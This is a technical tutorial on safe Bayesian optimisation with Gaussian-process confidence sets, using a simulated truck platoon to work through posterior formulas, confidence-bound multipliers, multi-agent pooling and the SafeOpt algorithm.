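# Safe multi-agent Bayesian optimisation with Gaussian-process confidence sets

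## The problem and the tools it needs

Bayesian optimisation finds good settings for a system when each trial takes a lot of time or money and there is no known formula for the outcome. After each trial, a statistical model predicts how untried settings would perform and how uncertain each prediction is. The method uses both to choose the setting that looks most useful to try next. Engineers use it to tune controllers, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that did so on real hardware. It notes that tens of experiments may be enough where deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions.

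Safe Bayesian optimisation adds the condition that no trial may break a safety limit, even though nobody knows in advance which settings break it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) set out the problem in the form that most later work has kept. One of its applications was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad trial causes the patient pain. The problem gets harder when several agents tune at once, because one agent's choice can make another's unsafe.

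The example is a platoon of trucks in which the leader drives at constant speed and each follower tries to keep a fixed distance from the truck in front. Each follower's controller multiplies the error in the distances by a number, the gain, and passes the result to the motor. The truck drifts if the gain is too low and overreacts if it is too high. The right gain depends on mass, tyres and air drag, which differ from truck to truck, so the trucks try out gains on the road and score each run. In *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) simulate such a platoon with four followers. Their score drops when the distances stray from the target or become small, and a score of −1 corresponds to a crash or a very large deviation.

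Suppose at first that only one follower tunes its gain. Let D be the set of gains it could use and f(x) the unknown score of gain x. In round t the truck drives with gain x_t and records y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t, where ε_t is noise. The problem is then:

maximise f(x) over x in D, subject to f(x_t) ≥ h in every round t = 1, 2, …

The number h is the safety threshold. The constraint applies to every gain the truck drives with, x_1, x_2 and so on, and to the gain it finally settles on. Here one function serves as both reward and safety measure. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) has the more general form, with an objective and several constraint functions, each with its own threshold. For example, a truck could maximise fuel economy subject to limits on its smallest gap and its hardest braking.

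The condition applies to the underlying value f(x_t), and the reading y_t may fall on either side of that value. This is appropriate if the noise is sensor error. But if the noise comes from the run itself, such as a gust of wind, a gain x with f(x) just above h can still produce a bad run. Stenger and colleagues instead constrain the noisy outcome of each trial. Anyone using the more common constraint on f(x) has to include a margin for gusts in h.

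### Safe on the way, or only at the end

Ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation, as Stenger and colleagues define it, is less strict because only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint. Some methods fall between the two by allowing a fixed number of violations during the search, called a failure budget. Others bound the sum of all violations over the search. In *Constrained Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization through Optimistic Constraints Estimation* (2024), this sum grows more slowly than the number of rounds for smooth enough functions, so the average violation tends to zero. This is useful when a violation means a spoiled batch, but it does little for a truck, because the average can be small even if the truck collides with something early on.

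The strict rule can also limit useful exploration. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out that some robots can crash without damage, and that allowing a few crashes then permits bolder exploration and may lead to a better controller. They reserve strictly safe methods for cases where a single violation would be very damaging. Even then, the guarantee is only that all trials are safe together with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the user picks.

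### The Gaussian process, with a posterior worked out by hand

To judge an untried gain, the truck needs a prediction with an error margin. A Gaussian process (GP) supplies both. It is a probability distribution over functions: take any finite list of gains, and the scores at those gains follow a joint normal distribution. Two ingredients determine it, a mean function (usually zero) and a kernel k(x, x'), which is the covariance between the scores at x and x'. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describe a kernel intuitively as a measure of similarity between two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, in their convention

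k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')² / w²),

which equals 1 when the gains coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth w sets how fast. (Many papers write 2w² in the denominator, so bandwidths from different papers are not directly comparable.)

After t trials at x_1, …, x_t with readings y_1, …, y_t, the GP has a new mean and a new variance at every x:

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ y_t

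σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here y_t is the column of all readings so far, k_t(x) is the column of kernel values between x and the tried gains, K_t is the table of kernel values among the tried gains, I is the identity matrix, and σ² without a subscript is the variance of the noise. The mean at x is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance at x is its prior value k(x, x) minus a term for what the trials have revealed about x.

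With one trial the matrices are single numbers. Shift the score so that h = 0, and take w = 2 and σ² = 0.1 (all numbers in this example are invented). The truck drives with gain 4 and reads a score of 1. What does that imply for gain 4.8? The kernel value is exp(−0.8²/4) = 0.852. The mean is 0.852 × 1 / 1.1 = 0.77, the variance is 1 − 0.852²/1.1 = 0.34, and the standard deviation is therefore 0.58. If one takes the mean minus two standard deviations as a cautious lower estimate, the result is −0.39, below the threshold. The prediction for gain 4.8 is good and the truck still may not try it. (How many standard deviations a proof requires is a separate question, and two is only a placeholder.)

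Gain 4.4 passes, with a lower estimate of 0.07. Suppose the truck drives with this gain and the measurement is again 1. K_t is now a two-by-two matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.961 off the diagonal, and the same formulas give the last two columns below.

| Gain | Mean and standard deviation after the trial at 4 | Lower estimate | Mean and standard deviation after trials at 4 and 4.4 | Lower estimate |
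|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.91, 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.95, 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 4.4 | 0.87, 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.95, 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 4.8 | 0.77, 0.58 | −0.39 | 0.88, 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 8.0 | 0.02, 1.00 | −1.98 | 0.03, 1.00 | −1.97 |

The second trial raises the lower estimate at gain 4.8 above the safety threshold. Repeating gain 4 could never have done this. Even if endless repetition fixed f(4) at exactly 1, the lower estimate at 4.8 would rise no higher than −0.19, because it would still be uncertain how f changes between the two gains. The truck therefore has to try a gain closer to 4.8 first.

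The readings y_t appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the variance, so with a fixed kernel, the error margin depends only on where the truck has sampled. A surprising reading shifts the prediction but does not widen the margin, so a badly chosen kernel can produce narrow intervals that miss the true value.

### Kernel, norm and slope

The GP's variance is only as good as the assumption behind it, and for a safety guarantee that assumption usually concerns one fixed function. The trucks have some true f, and chance enters through the noise in the readings. The usual assumption is that f belongs to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel and that its norm there is limited. The space consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ_i a_i k(x, x_i), together with the limits of such sums. For a finite sum the norm is a matter of arithmetic:

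‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j).

Kanagawa and colleagues explain that this norm grows with both the size and the roughness of a function. Two bumps, one at gain 4 and one at 4.4, with w = 2 as before, show how much roughness matters. To get a score of 1 at both gains, each bump needs a weight of 0.51, and the norm is 1.01. To get 1 at gain 4 and −1 at gain 4.4, the weights must be 25.5 and −25.5, and the norm is 7.14. Assuming that the norm of f is at most 2 therefore rules out a drop that large between those two gains.

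Papers differ on what the assumed limit B applies to. Tokmak and colleagues limit the norm itself, ‖f‖ ≤ B, while Sui and colleagues limit its square, ‖f‖² ≤ B. For the function with the cliff, B must be at least 7.14 under the first convention and 51 under the second.

Proofs that rely on B use the GP formulas to compute intervals and do not assume that f is a random draw from the GP. That would be a different assumption. When the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the squared-exponential kernel on an interval, a draw from the GP is slightly too rough to belong to the RKHS with probability one, as Kanagawa and colleagues recall.

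Lipschitz continuity is a simpler way to limit roughness. A function is L-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L · d(x, x') for all pairs of points, where d is a distance, so L limits the rate of change. If f(4) = 1 exactly and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of gain, then every gain from 3.5 to 4.5 has a score of at least 0. An engineer can reason about L from experience with the machine, whereas Fiedler and colleagues consider B very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge.

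The two limits are related. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, sets out the classic result that the RKHS norm is itself a Lipschitz constant, provided one measures distance with the kernel:

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖ · d_k(x, x'), where d_k(x, x')² = k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x').

Between gains 4 and 4.4 this kernel distance is 0.28, so a drop of 2 needs a norm of at least 2/0.28 = 7.14. This is the figure found above, so no other arrangement of bumps could produce the cliff with a smaller norm. For the squared-exponential kernel, d_k is at most √2/w times the ordinary distance, so a function with norm at most B has Lipschitz constant L = √2·B/w. But Fiedler warns that a kernel can be Lipschitz without its functions being Lipschitz in the ordinary distance. With the kernel exp(−|x − x'|/w), for example, d_k shrinks only like the square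 root of the distance between close points, so a bound on the norm does not bound the slope.

### Why the search needs a safe place to start

Suppose the truck has run without trouble at gains 4 and 4.4, and we assume nothing about f. Some functions that fit both runs fall below h at 4.8, and others stay above it. Both possibilities remain after any finite number of runs at other gains. Sui and colleagues call the problem without assumptions "clearly a hopeless task". Limiting how rough f can be rules out functions that fall below h too close to the data.

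Such a limit is still not enough to guarantee that the first trial is safe. Before any trials, the GP in the example has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at every gain, so the lower estimate is −2 everywhere and no gain passes. A norm of at most B guarantees only that f(x) ≥ −B (for a kernel with k(x, x) = 1), which is not enough to certify any gain as safe unless the threshold is −B or lower. The method therefore needs a seed set S_0, a non-empty set of settings known to be safe before learning starts. In practice, this may be just the gain that the truck already uses.

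The seed also limits where the search can end. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which concerns mobile networks, notes that the search converges to a point it can reach from the initial safe region through safe steps, and that with a poor seed and cautious parameters it may never leave its starting neighbourhood. If the safe gains form two intervals separated by unsafe gains, a truck that starts in one interval may never reach the other, even if the best gain lies there.

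### From one truck to a platoon

When all the followers tune at once, each trial tests a joint action a_t = (a_t^(1), …, a_t^(N)), a list of gains with one entry for each of the N agents. Tokmak and colleagues state the team's problem in the same form as before: maximise f(a) subject to f(a_t) ≥ h in every round. The seed is also a joint action. They start from gains of 4, 5, 4 and 5, which must be safe in combination.

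How much the agents need to know about each other depends on the constraint. A separable constraint splits into conditions g_i(a^(i)) ≥ h_i, one per agent, each of which depends only on that agent's own choice. For example, a limit on how far each truck overshoots its set speed would be separable if each truck tested its cruise control on an empty track. The safe joint actions are then all the combinations of individually safe choices, and each truck can certify its own choices. A coupled constraint has a value that depends on the joint action. The smallest gap in the platoon is coupled because how hard one truck brakes depends on its gain, and whether the truck behind keeps its distance depends on both gains. The set of safe joint actions can then have any shape, and whether gain 6 is safe for truck 2 may depend on the other trucks' gains.

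Whether rewards are coupled or separable does not depend on the constraint. For example, a platoon's fuel consumption depends on how every vehicle is driven, whatever form the safety limit takes.

The problem also depends on what each agent can observe. A central coordinator collects every agent's choice and every score, then picks the whole joint action. Mathematically, this is the single-truck problem with a longer input, but the number of joint actions grows quickly. With ten candidate gains per truck, four trucks have 10,000 joint actions and eight have 100 million. Tokmak and colleagues do without a coordinator. Their agents are arranged in a row, and each tells its gain only to its immediate neighbours, which may not pass it on. All agents receive the same score for the run. In a row of four, the second truck knows the first three gains but not the fourth. If the fourth truck changes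 its gain between runs, the second can see the same three gains twice and get different scores, even without noise. The GP formulas above assume that f has one value at each input, which is no longer true for the inputs the second truck sees.

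## How the confidence intervals are proved and how wide they are

A safety guarantee cannot rest on the two standard deviations of the worked example. It needs a multiplier that provably keeps f inside its intervals. Call the multiplier b_t. In round t the interval at gain x has the ends

l_t(x) = μ_{t−1}(x) − b_t σ_{t−1}(x) and u_t(x) = μ_{t−1}(x) + b_t σ_{t−1}(x).

Some papers write β_t for the multiplier and others √β_t, so a β_t of 9 can mean nine standard deviations or three.

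The confidence event is that f(x) lies between l_t(x) and u_t(x) for every x in D and every round t ≥ 1. The task is to find a b_t that gives this event a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the event occurs, a truck that drives only with gains whose lower bound is at least h never makes an unsafe trial. The probability that it never makes an unsafe trial is therefore also at least 1 − δ.

### Why 95% at each gain is not enough

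Suppose 100 candidate gains all have true scores just below h, and each has an ordinary 95% interval. Each lower bound has about a 2.5% chance of being too high. If the errors were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one unsafe gain passed the test. The truck searches for gains that pass, so it would find that one. Neighbouring gains share much of their error, which lowers the 92% figure, but the search still favours gains whose scores are overestimated. Each new round adds another chance for an unsafe gain to pass.

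Adaptive sampling adds a bias. Suppose a gain has a true score of 0, and each reading has noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The truck drives with this gain once. If the reading is +1, it moves on. If the reading is −1, it repeats the run and averages the two. The average is 1 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is +1/4 even though each reading is unbiased. Safe exploration works in much the same way, because the truck moves outwards only after good readings. The textbook interval assumes a fixed set of trials, so it doesn't account for this bias.

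### If the function is a random draw

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) proves confidence intervals for f under each of two assumptions about f. The paper studies optimisation without a safety constraint, but the intervals also hold with one.

Under the Bayesian assumption, f is a random draw from the GP itself and the noise is normal with known variance. Given the readings so far, f(x) then has exactly the normal distribution that the GP formulas give. The way the truck chose its gains does not matter, because the earlier readings already determine those choices. The probability that f(x) is more than b standard deviations from the mean is at most exp(−b²/2). The rest is a union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities. Srinivas and colleagues allot round t the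 share 6δ/(π²t²) of the failure probability, since these shares add up to δ, and divide it equally among the |D| gains. This gives

b_t² = 2 ln(|D| π² t² / (6δ)).

With 100 gains, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, b_t is 5.9. If only the interval at the next gain to be tried had to hold, the factor |D| would not be needed and b_t would be 5.0. Methods that use the interval at one gain to certify another need the larger value.

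The probability 1 − δ is an average over functions drawn from the GP. An engineer with one particular truck may prefer the frequentist guarantee, which holds for every fixed f with norm at most B. Neither guarantee implies the other, because a function drawn from the GP almost surely has no finite norm.

### If the function is fixed

The frequentist proof is easiest to follow in the version that Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, gave. Write λ for the number that the GP formulas add to the diagonal of K_t (σ² in the truck example). The posterior mean is a weighted sum of readings with weights w = (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x), and each reading is a true value plus noise. So

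f(x) − μ_t(x) = [f(x) − Σ_s w_s f(x_s)] − Σ_s w_s ε_s.

The bracket is the error that would remain if all readings were perfect. In an RKHS, the value of f at x is the inner product of f with k(x, ·), so the bracket is the inner product of f with r = k(x, ·) − Σ_s w_s k(x_s, ·) and is at most ‖f‖ · ‖r‖. Multiplying out gives ‖r‖² = σ_t²(x) − λ Σ_s w_s², so the bracket is at most B σ_t(x), a bound that involves no probability. For example, after the single trial at gain 4, ‖r‖ at gain 4.8 is 0.53 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.58, so if f has norm at most 1, a prediction at 4.8 from a noise-free reading is off by at most 0.53.

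For the noise sum, Chowdhury and Gopalan show that

|Σ_s w_s ε_s| ≤ σ_t(x) · E_t / √λ, where E_t² = εᵀ K_t (K_t + λI)⁻¹ ε

and ε is the column of all noise values so far. E_t does not depend on x. A single bound on E_t therefore covers every gain at once, even when there are infinitely many, and the factor |D| disappears.

The proof still has to bound E_t in all rounds. The noise ε_t has to be conditionally R-sub-Gaussian, which means that, given everything before it, including the choice of x_t, the expected value of exp(aε_t) is at most exp(a²R²/2) for every number a. Normal noise with standard deviation R satisfies this, and so does any noise that stays between −R and R and has mean zero given the past.

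The argument resembles a betting game. We set R = 1 and λ = 1 to keep the formulas short. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and picks a function g. In each round, after the truck has fixed x_s but before the reading arrives, the gambler places a bet on the noise that multiplies the capital by exp(g(x_s) ε_s − g(x_s)²/2). Because the noise is sub-Gaussian, this factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the capital cannot grow on average. This holds for any rule the truck uses to pick its gains, including adaptive sampling, as long as each gain is fixed before its own noise occurs.

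Chowdhury and Gopalan then average the capital over all functions g that a GP with kernel k could produce. The average has a closed form,

M_t = det(I + K_t)^(−1/2) · exp(E_t²/2),

and its expected value is still at most 1. Now let the gambler stop in the first round in which M_t exceeds 1/δ. Stopping cannot raise the expected capital above 1 either, so the probability that such a round ever comes is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

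E_t² ≤ ln det(I + K_t) + 2 ln(1/δ) in every round.

This is a self-normalised martingale inequality. A martingale is a mathematical model of a fair game, and "self-normalised" means that the noise is measured relative to a matrix built from the sampled points. The stopping argument covers all rounds at once, so the proof does not need to divide δ among them.

One complication is that K_t has no inverse once the truck repeats a gain. Chowdhury and Gopalan get round it with a second average, over small random bets, and by setting λ to 1 + 2/T for a search of T rounds. This costs an extra 1 in their final formula:

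b_t = B + R √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

### What the information gain measures

The maximum information gain γ_t replaces the determinant. For a set A of tried gains, ½ ln det(I + K_A/λ) is the amount of information that the readings at A would give about f if the GP model were true, and γ_t is the largest value of this quantity over all sets of t gains.

With the truck's kernel and λ = 0.1, one trial gives 1.20 units of information. A second trial brings the total to 1.52 if it repeats the first at gain 4, to 1.68 at gain 4.4, and to 2.40 at gain 8, about which the first trial revealed almost nothing. Smooth kernels relate distant points more strongly, so new trials soon add little information and γ_t grows slowly. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, γ_t grows no faster than (ln t)^(d+1) for the squared-exponential kernel with d inputs. For the rougher Matérn kernels,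 their bound is t raised to a power below 1, times a logarithm.

The exponent d + 1 grows with the size of the team. A coordinator that tunes one controller gain in each of four trucks has d = 4, so the exponent rises from 2 for one truck to 5. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) face the same growth in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, where they tune several coupled control loops of a motor together. They use a kernel that is a sum of smaller kernels, each depending on only a few of the controller gains. The information gain is then at most the sum of the information gains of the smaller kernels. This helps only if the true functions are close to sums of functions of a few controller gains each.

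Finding γ_t exactly is computationally hard, but it can be bounded from above. Repeatedly picking the gain with the largest posterior variance produces a set with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum information. Dividing that set's information by 0.63 therefore gives an upper bound on γ_t. The bound can be computed without any driving, because the posterior variance does not depend on the measured values.

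### From a thousand standard deviations to a handful

The earliest frequentist bound for this setting was much wider. Srinivas and colleagues assumed that the noise has mean zero given the past and never exceeds σ in size, and they proved the confidence event for

b_t = √β_t with β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ),

where B limits the squared norm. Sui and colleagues adopted this formula in 2015 for SafeOpt, their safe optimisation algorithm.

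With γ = 10, t = 100, δ = 0.05, B = 1 and a noise level of 0.1, ln(100/0.05) is 7.60, its cube is 439, β_t is about 1.32 million and the multiplier is 1,148. (With B = 1, it makes no difference whether B limits the norm or its square.) If the predicted score of a gain is 1 and the threshold is 0, the gain passes only when its posterior standard deviation is below 1/1,148. With λ = 0.01, that takes about 13,000 runs at this gain, even if the multiplier stopped growing in the meantime.

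Much of this width comes from the method of proof. Srinivas and colleagues used Freedman's inequality, which limits a sum of bounded random steps through their variances. They argued round by round, assuming the intervals had held so far, then added up the failure probabilities of all rounds. They also rounded up generously, since the last step of their proof needs only β_t ≥ 144 γ ln(t²/δ) and a weaker second condition, which would give a multiplier of about 133 here. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017), which has its own self-normalised bound, describes the 2009 bound as "quite loose".

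Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári had already used the betting argument in 2011 for a simpler case, linear functions with finitely many coefficients. Chowdhury and Gopalan explain that the 2011 bound grows with the number of coefficients, which is infinite for a kernel such as the squared exponential. They remove this dependence by averaging over GP functions. They also assume sub-Gaussian noise instead of bounded noise. For the numbers above, their multiplier is 1 + 0.1 × √(2 × 14.0) = 1.5.

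That figure holds only for their choice of λ, which is close to 1. For any other λ the same proof puts R/√λ in place of R. With λ = σ² = 0.01, as in GP formulas that add the noise variance to the diagonal, the multiplier becomes 1 + √(2 × 14.0) = 6.3. The resulting interval can still be narrower, because σ_t(x) also depends on λ. After one reading at a gain, the half-width there is 1.5 × 0.71 = 1.1 with λ near 1, and 6.3 × 0.10 = 0.63 with λ = 0.01. (For a given kernel γ also rises as λ falls, so keeping it at 10 makes the second figure somewhat too small.)

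Work on safe exploration often uses a slightly different formula. For a single agent, the version in Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control*, reads

b_t = B + 4σ √(γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

which is 1 + 0.4 × 3.74 = 2.5 here. Their GP formulas add σ² to the diagonal, and for that choice the proof above gives 6.3 instead. The factor 4σ is large enough for the proof only if λ is at least 1/8. The difference can matter. When a truck repeats one gain many times with λ = σ², the noise left in the posterior mean has a standard deviation almost equal to σ_t(x). With σ = 0.01 and γ still 10, the 4σ formula gives a multiplier of 1.15, and normal noise exceeds 1.15 standard deviations about a quarter of the time.

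| Bound | Assumption about f | Assumption about the noise | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, Bayesian, 100 gains | random draw from the GP | independent, normal, known variance | 5.9 |
| Srinivas and colleagues, frequentist | squared norm at most B | mean zero given the past, size at most σ | 1,148 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan, λ near 1 | norm at most B | conditionally R-sub-Gaussian | 1.5 |
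| The same proof with λ = 0.01 | norm at most B | conditionally R-sub-Gaussian | 6.3 |
| Prajapat and colleagues, one agent | norm at most B | independent, normal | 2.5 |

### Bounds that use the data

The proof uses a determinant computed from the gains the truck has actually tried, and γ_t is only an upper limit on it. Anyone running the method can compute this determinant after each round and use it instead of γ_t, which often gives narrower intervals. If the truck tries gains that move outwards in small steps, it collects less information than t widely spaced trials would, so its intervals are narrower than those from the formula with γ_t.

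Other refinements concern the noise. Freedman's inequality normally needs a limit on the total variance that is fixed in advance. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) extends it to limits that depend on earlier data and derives a self-normalised bound from the result. The intervals can then reflect how noisy the sampled points are, whereas a single constant R has to cover the noisiest point.

Assuming sub-Gaussian noise rules out heavy tails, such as those of network delays. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) assumes instead that the noise can be simulated. In each round, the algorithm draws simulated noise values and takes the largest absolute value as a limit for that round's real noise. The multiplier is then at most ‖f‖ plus the root of the summed squares of these limits, divided by √λ. For one function, with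 both of the paper's failure probabilities set to 0.05, round 100 takes 248 simulated values. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, the largest absolute value is typically about 0.3, and the multiplier is roughly 30 with λ = 0.01. The multiplier also keeps growing like √t. It is this large because the bound covers almost any noise distribution, including one that changes with the gain.

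The per-round noise limits also give a weaker guarantee than the confidence event. In each round the noise may exceed its limit with probability up to ν, so at ν = 0.05 the chance that 100 independent readings all stay within their limits could be as low as 0.6%. An interval may still hold when a few readings exceed their limits, because it depends on the sum of the squared noise, but this does not follow from the per-round limits alone.

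### When N agents pool their readings

Prajapat and colleagues consider a team of N agents that explores a map with an unknown hazard. In every round, each agent measures the hazard at its own location, and all readings go into one GP. After t rounds the GP contains Nt readings, so γ_t in the multiplier becomes γ_{Nt}.

The proof needs no other change. The N readings of a round can be treated, in any order, as N successive trials of a single agent. The betting argument requires only that each location is fixed before its own noise occurs. This holds for any order because data from earlier rounds determine all the locations in a round. An agent may also take its team-mates' chosen locations into account, since the earlier data determine those too. Using slightly old data makes the intervals wider than they could be, but they remain valid.

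Each agent's noise must remain sub-Gaussian conditional on the other agents' noise in the same round. If one gust disturbs all the agents' sensors at once, the first reading partly predicts the noise in the second, and the proof fails. Pooling also requires that all agents measure the same function. In the platoon, a run produces one shared score for one joint action, so four trucks together get one reading per round.

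Where pooling applies, it usually narrows the intervals. Suppose three agents explore a two-dimensional map and γ grows like (ln t)³. After 100 rounds, pooling raises γ from 10 to 19 and the multiplier with λ = σ² from 6.3 to 7.8. But three times as many readings at a location shrink the standard deviation there by a factor of about 1.7, so the interval is still more than a quarter narrower.

### Dividing δ among constraints and agents

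The limits on a truck's smallest gap and hardest braking each involve a separate unknown function. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several such constraints. Wang and colleagues therefore define a single confidence event that covers the objective and all the safety functions, at all points and in all rounds.

The simplest way to obtain such an event from bounds for single functions is to give each of m functions the failure probability δ/m. By the union bound, all the intervals then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, whether or not the functions or their noise are related. This widens the intervals only slightly, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. With λ = σ² and the numbers used above, the multiplier rises from 6.3 to 6.5 with four functions and to 7.1 with 100.

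Alternatively, one can treat the m functions as one function with the index as an extra input. This needs only one δ, but every round gives m readings of the larger function. If the model treats the functions as unrelated, their information gains add up. For four functions with a gain of 10 each, the total is 40, which raises the noise part of the multiplier from 5.3 to 9.4. Dividing δ among the functions raises it only to 5.5.

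Prajapat and colleagues model the hazard and the quantity of interest separately and use ln(1/δ) for both, without dividing δ between them. Safety depends only on the hazard model, so it still holds with probability 1 − δ. Their claim that the team also finds a nearly optimal arrangement depends on both models, so the union bound gives it a probability of only 1 − 2δ, or 90% at δ = 0.05. Using δ/2 for each model would restore 1 − δ.

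The same arithmetic applies to agents that keep separate models. A team that pools its readings in one GP has one confidence event for each function, however many agents there are. If N agents each certify their choices with their own GP, there are N events for each function, and each agent should use δ/N. If each agent uses δ = 0.05 instead, the union bound guarantees joint coverage with a probability of at least 80% for four agents and gives no guarantee for twenty.

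## SafeOpt, the single-agent guarantee that the others extend

Even with valid confidence intervals, the truck needs one rule for which gains it may try and another for which of those to try next. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, provides both rules. Stenger and colleagues still describe its use of confidence bounds as the most popular way to identify the safe set.

SafeOpt needs a finite set D of candidate gains, a kernel, the threshold h, a seed set S_0 and a Lipschitz constant L. Write Q_t(x) for the confidence interval of the previous section, the GP mean plus or minus b_t standard deviations. At the start of each round, SafeOpt intersects this interval with all the earlier ones:

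C_t(x) = C_{t−1}(x) ∩ Q_t(x).

The starting interval C_0(x) is [h, ∞) for seeds and the whole real line for all other gains. From here on, l_t(x) and u_t(x) are the lower and upper ends of C_t(x). The confidence event already covers all rounds, so intersecting the intervals does not lower the probability that they hold. The intersection ensures that lower bounds never fall and upper bounds never rise. But a lower bound that is too high in one round stays too high for the rest of the search.

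A gain x' then belongs to the safe set S_t if some gain x in the previous safe set S_{t−1} satisfies

l_t(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h.

The left side is the lowest score x' could have if x scores at the bottom of its interval and the score falls from x to x' at the maximum rate, L.

SafeOpt picks the next trial from two subsets of S_t, the expanders and the potential maximisers. A gain x in S_t is an expander if u_t(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h for at least one x' outside S_t, which means that x' would be certified safe if the value at x equalled its upper bound u_t(x). A gain in S_t is a potential maximiser if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in S_t, so it could still be the best safe gain. The truck tries the gain with the widest interval in either subset.

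### Ten gains on a line

Suppose that the truck can use gains 1 to 10, the threshold is 0, and the score changes by at most L = 0.5 per unit of gain. The true scores, which the truck does not know, are these:

| Gain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.40 |

The truck already uses gain 4, so that gain is the seed. To keep the arithmetic short, the kernel in this example treats different gains as unrelated, so a reading narrows the interval only at the gain where it was taken. SafeOpt can then infer that neighbouring gains are safe only by using L. The noise has standard deviation 0.1 but happens to be zero in every round, and the multiplier is again the placeholder 2. An untried gain has an interval from −2 to 2, and a first reading narrows it to a width of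 0.40.

| Round | Safe set | Gain tried | Interval after the reading | Newly certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.59 to 0.99 | 3 and 5 |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 0.44 to 0.84 | none |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 3 | 0.89 to 1.29 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 | 0.59 to 0.99 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 | 0.20 to 0.60 | none |
| 6 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 0.51 to 0.79 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 to 6 | 6 | 0.05 to 0.45 | none |

After round 1, the lower bound of 0.59 at gain 4 is large enough for one step of 0.5 but not two, so gains 3 and 5 become safe and gains 2 and 6 do not. Gains 3 and 5 are then equally uncertain, and the truck happens to try gain 5 first. The lower bound of 0.44 at gain 5 is too low to certify gain 6.

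By round 6 the truck has tried every safe gain once. Gain 1 is no longer a candidate. Its score is at most 0.60, below gain 3's lower bound of 0.89, and it is too far from gain 6 to certify that gain as safe. Gain 5 is still an expander because a score of 0.84 there would certify gain 6. Gains 2, 3 and 4 are potential maximisers. The intervals for these four candidates are equally wide, and the truck happens to repeat gain 5. The second reading raises gain 5's lower bound to 0.51, just enough to certify gain 6.

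Gain 6 scores at most 0.45, and a step to gain 7 needs 0.5, so no expanders are left. In rounds 8 to 10 the truck repeats gains 2, 3 and 4. This raises the lower bound at gain 3 to 0.95 and lowers the upper bounds at gains 2 and 4 to 0.94, so gain 3 is the only candidate left.

The truck never tries gains 8, 9 and 10, although all three are safe and gain 10 is the best. It also does not find out that gain 7 is unsafe. Repeating gain 6 would not help because its true score is only 0.25.

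A dip can block the search even if every gain in it is safe. If gain 7 scored +0.10, the score at gain 6 would still not be enough to certify it. A finer grid would help in that case. With candidate gains 0.1 apart, each step lowers the guaranteed score by only 0.05, so the truck could cross a dip that never falls below 0.10, as long as it measures the scores along the way to within 0.05.

### Why every trial is safe

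Assume that the confidence event occurs, that f is L-Lipschitz and that the seeds are safe. Take any round t and any gain x' in S_t. By the rule, there is a gain x in S_{t−1} with l_t(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h. Therefore

f(x') ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ l_t(x) − L · d(x, x') ≥ h.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, the second holds because f(x) lies in its interval, and the third is the rule. SafeOpt tries only gains in S_t, so every trial is safe. The seeds must be safe because their starting interval [h, ∞) would otherwise exclude their true scores.

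This proof does not use expanders, potential maximisers or interval widths, so any other way of choosing a gain from S_t would be just as safe. A team therefore has a lot of freedom in how it picks its next joint action, as long as the joint action the agents actually carry out is in S_t.

Since the confidence event covers all rounds, the probability of at least 1 − δ applies to the whole run, however long it is. If a manufacturer tunes 1,000 trucks separately with δ = 0.05 and correct constants, it should expect no more than about 50 of them to make even one unsafe trial.

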